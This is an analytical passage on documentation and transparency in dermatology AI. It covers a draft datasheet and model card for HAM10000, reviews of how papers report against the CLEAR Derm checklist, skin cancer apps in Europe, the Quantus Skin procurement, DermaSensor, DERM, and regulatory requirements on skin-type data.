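HAM10000 has an unusually detailed paper, which makes it a good test of what a datasheet would add. Tschandl and colleagues submitted the paper in April 2018, only a month after the first draft of the datasheet proposal appeared, so they could hardly have been expected to follow the template. The draft datasheet below answers some of the main questions using only their paper, with "Not stated" where the paper lacks the information.

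| Question | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the team create the dataset? | To train and test software that diagnoses pigmented lesions. About 94% of the 13,786 images then in the ISIC archive showed moles or melanomas, so other pigmented lesions were scarce. |
| Who funded it? | Not stated |
| What does it contain? | 10,015 dermoscopic images: 7,756 from Vienna and 2,259 from Queensland |
| How many lesions and patients does it show? | Not stated |
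| Who are the patients? | In Vienna, people referred to a centre for patients at high risk of melanoma. In Queensland, patients of a primary care practice, typically with severe sun damage. |
| How large is each patient group? | Age and sex: not stated. Race, ethnicity and skin tone: not stated. |
| What information is missing from individual records? | Not stated |
| How did the team confirm the diagnoses? | Histopathology for 53.3% of images, and follow-up, consensus or confocal microscopy for the rest. Expected error rate: not stated. |
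| When did staff take the images? | Queensland: 2008 to May 2017. Vienna: from 2005 for the current database and from 2015 for MoleMax. Dates of the older film slides: not stated. |
| Did an ethics committee approve the work? | Yes, at both universities |
| Did patients consent, and can they withdraw? | Not stated |
| How did the team alter the images? | It cropped many of them and corrected those that were dark, yellow or green. Which images it corrected: not stated. |
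| Can users get the unaltered originals? | Not stated |
| What should users avoid? | The team excluded non-pigmented lesions and those under nails, in the eye or on mucous membranes. It warns that lay people's images may differ. Limits on use for dark skin: not stated. |
| What does the licence allow? | Non-commercial use with credit (CC BY-NC 4.0) |
| Who will correct errors and release updates? | The paper gives an email address. Plans for updates: not stated. |

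Some of these gaps would take more work to fill than others. Anyone can count the 7,470 lesions, or the images for each age and sex, from the published files. Only the creators can easily say who paid for the work, whether patients consented and whether the original images survive. The originals must have existed, because the paper compares the colours before and after correction. Skin tone would be harder to add, since the clinics may never have recorded it. If they didn't, the creators could only estimate it from the images, some of which they had colour-corrected.

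A datasheet would also have made it easier to check the image size. The paper describes crops of 800 by 600 pixels for the film slides and the MoleMax images, but the released images are 600 by 450. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to prepare new images in the same way.

### A model card for a HAM10000 classifier

The next table is a draft of the matching model card, using results for the HAM10000 model in the DDI study. A real card would also list the developer, version and date.

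| Model card entry | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Research on dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions |
| Out-of-scope uses | Phone photographs, rashes, non-pigmented lesions, and lesions under nails or on mucous membranes |
| Relevant factors | Age, sex, skin tone, body site, clinic and dermatoscope |
| Factors developers can test with HAM10000 | Age, sex and body site. Skin tone: cannot test, no labels. |
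| Training data | 67% of HAM10000's images show moles and 11% show melanomas. 77% come from Vienna. |
| Independence of the test data | Developers can keep all images of a lesion in one set. Whether a patient appears in both sets: cannot tell. |
| Overall result | AUROC of 0.92 on the original test data |
| Results by skin type on dermoscopic images | None |
| Results by skin type on clinical images (DDI) | AUROC of 0.72 on types I and II, and 0.57 on types V and VI |
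| Caveats | At its original threshold, the model found only about 4% of the cancers in DDI. |

Each "cannot" in the card comes from a gap in the dataset, which lacks skin tone labels and patient codes.

The card also makes the DDI results easier to interpret, because DDI consists of clinical images, which are outside the model's intended use. The model's poor results on DDI are good evidence against using it on ordinary photographs, but they don't show how well it works on dark skin seen through a dermatoscope. A paper that gave only the AUROC of 0.57 could lead readers to blame skin tone for a problem partly due to the type of image.

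### Changes, copies and web-scale data

A datasheet describes a dataset at one point in time. Gebru and colleagues recommend an updated datasheet for each new version, but they did not design datasheets to track versions. A 2018 datasheet for HAM10000, for example, would not have matched the labels in ISIC's 2019 challenge, which split the category for actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease.

The 2020 challenge data also changed after its release. ISIC's download page now has two versions of the training metadata, two sets of DICOM files and a list of duplicate images. ISIC explains there why it corrected the DICOM files, but not how the two versions of the metadata differ. Researchers who write only "we used the ISIC 2020 training data" haven't told readers which version they used or whether they removed the duplicates.

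Different parts of a dataset can even have different licences. For its 2018 challenge, ISIC released the images for outlining lesions without restrictions, but limited those for diagnosis, which include HAM10000, to non-commercial use. Chmielinski and colleagues admit that it is hard to keep a dataset nutrition label relevant when the dataset changes continually, but each label has a date, so users can at least tell whether it is older than a change.

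Copies of a dataset may also lack its documentation. *Multi-class Skin Cancer Classification Architecture Based on Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) used a Kaggle version of HAM10000. It describes the 327 images in the combined category as actinic keratosis and doesn't mention Bowen's disease, which most of them probably show. The original HAM10000 paper explains the category clearly, so better documentation there would not have prevented this. A Croissant checksum would match only exact copies, and someone who uploads a copy may write a new, less complete description.

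General-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 pose a different problem because developers train them on huge collections of material, much of it from the web. The Data Nutrition Project has published a label for one web-scale dataset, LAION-5B, but a summary of billions of images is unlikely to include the details a dermatologist needs, such as how many images show dark skin or which atlases they came from. Gebru and colleagues also point out that people who assemble data from websites often cannot ask for demographic information or consent.

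A model card may not show whether a proprietary training set includes a tester's images, because Mitchell and colleagues allow developers to give only basic information about such data. Testers can reduce the risk of overlap by using new images that have never been online.

### Do checklists reward box-ticking?

A fair objection to checklists is that they encourage people to fill in boxes instead of improving their data. CLEAR Derm is open to this objection because readers mark only whether a description is present. A paper could get a tick for all 25 items even if its authors had no skin tone data, external test set or biopsy results, as long as they said so and described everything else. A paper with a strong external test and a biopsy for every cancer would get fewer ticks if its authors forgot to describe the image artifacts, so using the number of ticks as a quality score would rank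 the weaker study first.

Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, say that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of its creators and that standardisation is unlikely to prevent misleading results, at least in the near term. They also recommend outside audits. Chmielinski and colleagues worry that someone could use a future version of their label to "ethics-wash" a flawed dataset. Alderman and colleagues intend their recommendations to prompt questions "rather than acting as a checklist", and Gebru and colleagues say much the same about datasheets. An honest datasheet could also expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives it a reason to be vague.

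An explicit "not recorded" is useful because a blank skin type column is ambiguous. The clinic may never have asked, the collectors may have removed the answers for privacy, or someone may have lost the column while copying the files. A tester who reads "The clinic did not record skin type" knows there is no hidden column to request, and can choose another dataset or ask dermatologists to rate skin type from the images. If the entry is "We recorded skin type but can't release it", the tester should instead ask for totals or for a test that the hospital runs itself.

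Answering the questions can also change what researchers do next. Elfer and colleagues applied CLEARR-AI to their own pilot study of breast cancer slides. They reported that they had not explicitly specified which patients to include and that the slides came with no additional metadata. For the main study, they set inclusion criteria and collected information about patients. One team testing its own framework is weak evidence that others would respond the same way.

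"Not recorded" is much less useful if it appears in the documentation for every new dataset, year after year. Journals could make these gaps harder to overlook by adding a second column to the checklist. For example, the first column would show whether authors addressed the use of an external test set, and the second whether they had one. Authors could then get credit for disclosing that they had no external test set without appearing to have used one.

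## How far papers, products and regulators follow these standards

Three reviews show how often dermatology AI papers include the information CLEAR Derm covers, but only one scored papers on the checklist itself.

Choy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses*, examined 64 studies of skin diseases other than benign and malignant growths. They judged 59 (92%) to be at high risk of bias, meaning that the choice of patients, labels or measurements could have distorted the results. For this assessment they adapted QUADAS-2, a general tool for judging studies of diagnostic tests, and they say only that their version is in line with the CLEAR Derm checklist. Venkatesh and colleagues later mistakenly described the assessment as one made with CLEAR Derm.

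Ratings like this are also hard to compare between reviews. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence models*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used QUADAS-2 on 45 studies of models that grade the severity of inflammatory skin disease, and rated only 14 (31%) at high risk of bias. Choy and colleagues had serious doubts about whether 62 of their 64 studies would apply in practice, while Cai and colleagues had little concern on this point about 43 of their 45. The two reviews covered different studies and also applied different standards, since Choy's version of QUADAS-2 has questions about skin type and external testing. Cai's own reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Given these inconsistencies, counts of what the papers contain are more informative than the ratings.

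In *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, Soe, Kusnandar and colleagues (2025) scored 140 studies against the 25-item CLEAR Derm checklist, marking each item as present, partially present, absent or not applicable. They found inadequate reporting in all four parts of the checklist.

| | Choy and colleagues | Soe and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
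|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 64 | 140 | 45 |
| End of search | June 2022 | April 2024 | November 2023 |
| Skin type or tone | Reported in 10 (16%) | Reported in 8 (5.7%) | Reported in 10 (22%) |
| Labels | 49 (77%) stated the reference standard | 17 (12.1%) checked diagnoses with laboratory tests or clinicians' review | 44 (98%) used expert annotations |
| Test images from a separate source | 9 (14%) | 8 (5.7%), including newly collected images | 4 (9%) |
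| Public evaluation | Code available for 26 (41%) | Model public for 1 (0.7%) | – |

The figures for labels measure different things. Most of Choy's studies stated their reference standard, but a study can do that even if the standard is a single doctor's opinion of a photograph. Soe and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting studies that had checked the diagnoses. Only three of their 140 studies (2.1%) used standard disease codes.

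Studies that report skin type may still provide little evidence about dark skin. Of the ten such studies in Choy's review, only four gave the number of participants with each type, and more than 85% of the participants in those four had types II to IV. Soe found that eight studies reported skin tone and five compared results by skin tone. Both figures are low, but neither is exact, and they are hard to reconcile because the article's citations place only one study in both groups.

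### Has reporting improved since the checklist appeared?

No published study appears to compare dermatology AI papers from before and after December 2021, when CLEAR Derm came out. Choy's search ended only six months later, so most of the papers it covered could not have followed CLEAR Derm.

Most of the studies in Soe's review could have used the checklist, since 110 of the 140 were about mpox and followed the 2022 outbreak. Only eight of the 140 reported skin tone, so publishing a checklist was not enough to make authors in this area report it. Many mpox studies used the same few public image sets, which had little patient information to report. The checklist may have influenced other authors, though.

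A simple comparison of all papers before and after 2021 could therefore be misleading. In this hypothetical example, skin tone reporting improves in both kinds of study, but the overall rate falls by half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with clinic images | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Studies with public images | 0 of 50 (0%) | 2 of 180 (1%) |
| All studies | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

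A useful study would compare papers with similar image sources and check whether reporting increased more in journals that require the checklist than in journals that don't.

### Skin cancer apps in Europe

Buyers and patients usually know less about a product than readers know about a published model. The AI task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) measured how much app developers disclose, and Sangers, Shifai and colleagues published the results in the *International Journal of Dermatology* in July 2026. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026), they searched the Apple and Google app stores in January 2024 and found 420 dermatology apps available in Europe. They updated the search for AI skin cancer apps in May 2026, bringing the total for that group to 38.

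The reviewers compared these 38 apps with recommendations in *Position statement of the EADV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force* (2023). The number of apps in each row is calculated from the published percentage.

| Information | Apps that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Cost | 35 (92%) |
| Data privacy | 33 (87%) |
| Extent of clinical validation | 12 (32%) |
| Diverse skin tones in the training data | 8 (21%) |
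| Comparable performance across patient groups and devices | 5 (13%) |
| Monitoring after release | 3 (8%) |

These figures cover only what developers made public. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026), an earlier article on the same review, reports that most developers did not respond to requests for documents, so the reviewers relied mainly on app store pages and websites. Some of the other 30 developers may have trained on diverse skin tones without saying so. A developer can also truthfully call a training set diverse when only a few dozen of its many thousands of images show dark skin. The 13% is more worrying than the 21%, because patients need to know how well an app works on skin like theirs, whatever data it was trained on.

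The review also found that only 2% of the 420 apps reported a CE mark, which is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules. The other apps weren't necessarily breaking those rules, because the 420 include disease guides and other reference apps, many of which may not count as medical devices. The newest cancer apps give clearer cause for concern, because only one of the 17 that the reviewers added in 2026 had any link to peer-reviewed research.

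### Quantus Skin in the Basque Country

*Mole or cancer?* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish news organisation Civio, describes a public health service's purchase of a skin cancer system with these gaps. In 2022 the Basque health service, Osakidetza, awarded a €1.6 million contract for medical imaging algorithms to Transmural Biotech, owned by the insurer Asisa. The contract required sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%. One of the two algorithms Osakidetza chose was Quantus Skin, which estimates the risk of skin cancer from images that family doctors send to hospital dermatologists.

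Dermatologists at a Madrid hospital and optics researchers later tested Quantus Skin, with funding and technical help from the company. They found a sensitivity of 69.1% for melanoma and a specificity of 80.2%, both below the contract's threshold. They did not examine results by skin colour and acknowledged this as a main limitation.

The developers first trained the algorithm on about 56,000 ISIC images, then retrained it on images of 513 patients from the same hospital, all of them white. In the summary below its headline, Civio says the training data came only from white patients. This is true of the 513 patients, but nobody can confirm it for the ISIC images because few of them have a recorded skin type or ethnicity. Civio expects the algorithm to do worse on dark skin, which is reasonable given the results of similar models on DDI, but no published test of Quantus Skin has measured this.

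The company's chief executive, David Fernández Rodríguez, blamed the low sensitivity on images that did not follow the instructions, and said reliability improved after proper cropping. Civio points out that dermatologists experienced in photographing lesions took those images. If they found the instructions hard to follow, family doctors probably will too. Asked about the training data, Fernández Rodríguez said it consisted of "Caucasian males and females" and described the product as a tool "with its limitations".

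Osakidetza said in February 2025 that Quantus Skin had passed validation and was entering the integration phase. It later told Civio that testing continued and that its decisions would depend on the results, but it did not address the 85% threshold. In its public catalogue of algorithms, the Basque government states that Quantus Skin needs no measures to promote equality and non-discrimination. A public register is of little use to patients if officials can fill in the fairness field without results for separate groups.

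#### Why a high negative predictive value can mislead

Fernández Rodríguez also pointed to the algorithm's negative predictive value, the share of lesions it calls harmless that really are. This depends on how common melanoma is:

negative predictive value = C × (1 − p) / (C × (1 − p) + (1 − S) × p)

If 2.5% of lesions are melanoma, the sensitivity and specificity from the Madrid study give a negative predictive value of 99.0%, although the algorithm misses 31% of melanomas. A device that classified every lesion as harmless would have a negative predictive value of 97.5%. A buyer who saw only this measure could therefore badly misjudge the product.

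### What is public about DermaSensor and DERM

Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have authorised two systems for which much more information is available. DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. It shines light on a lesion and analyses how the tissue scatters it, so its training data consists of light measurements, not photographs. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses dermoscopic images. In 2024 it was the only such system approved to make decisions in the National Health Service (NHS) without a clinician's review.

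| | DermaSensor | DERM |
|---|---|---|
| Main test data | 1,579 lesions on 1,005 people | 33,693 lesions from 29,778 cases |
| Cancers counted | Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma | Melanoma |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Specificity | 20.7% | 81.8% |
| Skin types | 28% of patients in a separate analysis had types IV to VI | Types II and III were the most common |
| Results by skin type | Types I to III and IV to VI | Types I to IV and V to VI |

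The sensitivities and specificities aren't directly comparable, because the two systems look for different cancers in different patients.

#### DermaSensor

FDA's January 2024 decision summary for DermaSensor (copy hosted by Innolitics, a medical device software firm) includes a table of skin types in the data used to build the algorithm. Many papers leave this information out. Of the 1,067 people in the training data, eight had type V skin, three had type VI and 367 had no recorded type. The tuning data, used to adjust the algorithm, was more varied, and 70 of 438 people (16%) had type V or VI skin.

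Skin type was also a poor guide to race in the tuning data. Seventy people had type V or VI skin, but only 36 people in total were not recorded as White, so at least 34 of the 70 were recorded as White. Some people who describe themselves as White have brown skin, but errors in the skin type or race field could also explain the overlap.

In its summary, FDA warns that there is less data on how well DermaSensor detects melanoma in people with skin types IV to VI, and advises doctors to refer these patients' suspicious pigmented lesions mainly on clinical concern. It also says that nobody has tested the device on palms, on soles or under nails. Most melanomas in African Americans occur at these sites, so enrolling more patients with dark skin in the existing study would not have filled the gap in the data.

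CancerNetwork (2024) reported, from a conference presentation, a sensitivity of 96% for skin types I to III and 92% for types IV to VI. The 92% represents 44 of 48 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97%. This is good evidence against a very large drop in sensitivity, but it doesn't resolve FDA's concern because it combines three skin types and all the cancers in the analysis, without showing how many of the 48 were melanomas or how many were on type VI skin.

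#### DERM

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) analysed DERM's results at ten hospital services between April 2022 and January 2024. DERM labelled 776 of 835 melanomas as melanoma and another 19 as other suspicious lesions, which a dermatologist would then review. It would have cleared the remaining 40 (4.8% of all the melanomas). The true number of missed cancers could be higher because the reference labels combine clinicians' diagnoses with histopathology only where it was available. A melanoma that both DERM and the clinicians took for a harmless mole would count as a correct result unless the patient came back. NHS England found 24 lesions that patients brought back after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged the patient, and one was a melanoma.

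NHS England compared DERM with dermatologists mainly by negative predictive value and suggested 99% as a target for such systems. DERM achieved 99.8% in a population where 2.5% of lesions were melanomas. By the formula above, Quantus Skin's published accuracy would also just reach the target in that population. NHS England also recommends looking at sensitivity and other measures, because negative predictive value alone can be misleading, as the Quantus Skin figures show.

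A high negative predictive value is less reassuring for dark skin than for light skin, because melanoma is rarer in dark skin. If one in 1,000 lesions in a group is a melanoma, a system that misses all of them still has a negative predictive value of 99.9%. NHS England's appendix has separate results for skin types I to IV and types V to VI. Judging fairness from these results requires knowing how many melanomas there were in the darker group and how many DERM found. The appendices also include the CLEAR Derm checklist, which suggests that at least one large health service is aware of it.

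New versions of a product need their own test results. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* describes DERM Zero, which Skin Analytics unveiled in June 2026. DERM Zero works on 33 phone models without a dermatoscope. The NHS results came from dermoscopic images, so they don't measure how well the phone version works on any skin type.

### What regulators require

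FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), a final order from March 2026, sets explicit rules on skin type for one class of device, software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer to assess a lesion. Manufacturers must test these devices in patients who represent the intended users in age, body site and skin type. The label must describe the patients whose data was used to train the algorithm, and name any groups for whom the device may work less well or has not been validated. Sensitivity must exceed 90% for the lesions most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify another figure.

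The order also moved these devices from FDA's highest risk class to the middle one, so manufacturers can usually apply through a shorter process based on similarity to an existing device. In 2022, most members of FDA's advisory panel thought there was too little information to set adequate rules for this change. FDA disagreed, but it added the requirements on skin type and labelling in response to the panel's discussion. FDA also requires monitoring after release unless the evidence from before release is strong enough.

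The order does not cover DermaSensor, which falls under a separate regulation because its users are not trained in skin cancer. It also does not cover apps that people use on their own moles.

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI devices in general. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data and report performance by patient group, and it includes a sample model card. FDA guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can choose another way to meet the law.

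For *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 public FDA summaries of AI devices from all fields of medicine. They excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Among the remaining summaries, the share with evidence on fairness, such as results for separate groups, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. If the excluded summaries are counted, only 130 of 1,105 (11.8%) had such evidence over the whole period. The odds that a summary covered at least three of the audit's six topics barely changed from year to year.

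If a public summary leaves out a test result, the manufacturer may still have done the test, and FDA may have seen the result in the confidential part of the application. But doctors and patients can use only the public summary.

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required developers of certified health record software to show users standard information about the predictive models they supply, including how each model's developers chose the training data and assessed fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these model card requirements. The rule was always likely to have little effect on dermatology, because it covers models supplied with the record software, not skin apps that clinics buy separately.

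The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to use training and test data that represents the intended patients well enough and to examine it for bias. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Under either schedule, a company selling a skin cancer system in December 2026 does not yet have to meet them.

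#### The Australian proposal for labels

Ingvar and colleagues wrote their list of minimum labelling requirements for Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. More than 75% of the expert panel supported each of the ten items it considered: intended use, intended user, training and test data, algorithm design, image processing, clinical validation, performance, limitations, updates and adverse events. The panel also agreed that the same requirements should apply to every risk class, so a manufacturer could not avoid them by placing an app in a lower class.

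A few lines of such a label would have told Osakidetza a good deal about Quantus Skin:

| Item | Possible entry, from Civio's account |
|---|---|
| Training data | About 56,000 ISIC images, mostly without a recorded skin type, and images of 513 white patients |
| Clinical validation | One published study at a Madrid hospital |
| Performance | Sensitivity of 69.1% and specificity of 80.2% for melanoma |
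| Limitations | No results by skin colour. No published clinical results for other skin cancers. |

The Australian list is a consensus among experts. It becomes a duty only if the regulator adopts it.

### Voluntary standards, journal rules and legal duties

Voluntary standards are quick to write and easy to adapt to a new kind of image or model, but developers have less reason to follow them when they have little evidence to report. When the task force updated its app search, more than two years after the EADV's recommendations were published, most developers still disclosed little about validation or skin tone.

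Journals could make disclosure a condition of publication. Venkatesh and colleagues want figures on skin diversity to be mandatory in academic papers and for product approval. A journal can introduce such a rule without legislation, and its reviewers can return papers that omit the information. But authors can submit to another journal, and many products have no paper. A journal rule could have affected at most one of the 17 skin cancer apps that the EADV reviewers added in 2026.

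Legal duties apply even to products that have no published paper, but they work only if someone enforces them. The Basque contract set a numerical requirement, yet Osakidetza continued with Quantus Skin after a published study found that it did not meet the requirement. Laws also take time to come into force and can change before they do, as the European dates show. Hospitals can act sooner by refusing to buy a system until the company supplies results for the groups they treat, and by making payment depend on those results.

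Developers worry most about cost when they would have to collect new data. Doctors at a hospital in Seville that Civio visited diagnose about 150 melanomas a year, and only two or three are acral. One doctor there estimated that the hospital would need about 50 years to collect enough acral cases to train a model. A Spanish radiologist told Civio that retraining an algorithm on local patients is what would really work, but is "very expensive for both the company and the hospital".

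Testing can be just as demanding. A developer would need about 290 melanomas on type V or VI skin to reliably tell a sensitivity of 70% from one of 80%. If 1% of the melanomas in a population like DERM's were on such skin, the developer would have to examine about 1.2 million lesions to find that many. A law that required this precision for every skin type before sale would keep almost every product off the market, including ones that could help patients with dark skin. FDA's advisory panel suggested a more practical approach, in which manufacturers would study all skin types before approval, continue to collect data on the rarer groups afterwards, and disclose how many patients they had tested.

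The effort of reporting is a poor reason for developers to withhold information they already have. Counting the patients of each skin type in a finished dataset takes little work, and stating that nobody recorded skin type takes even less.

Trade secrets deserve some protection. A company may have spent years collecting images, and competitors could benefit from its code, its trained model or a list of its image sources. A table of patients by age, sex and skin type would help them much less. FDA published the skin types of the people whose data trained DermaSensor's algorithm, although the algorithm is proprietary. A company that considers such totals too sensitive could let an independent laboratory test the product on the laboratory's own patients and publish the results by group, without revealing anything about the training data.
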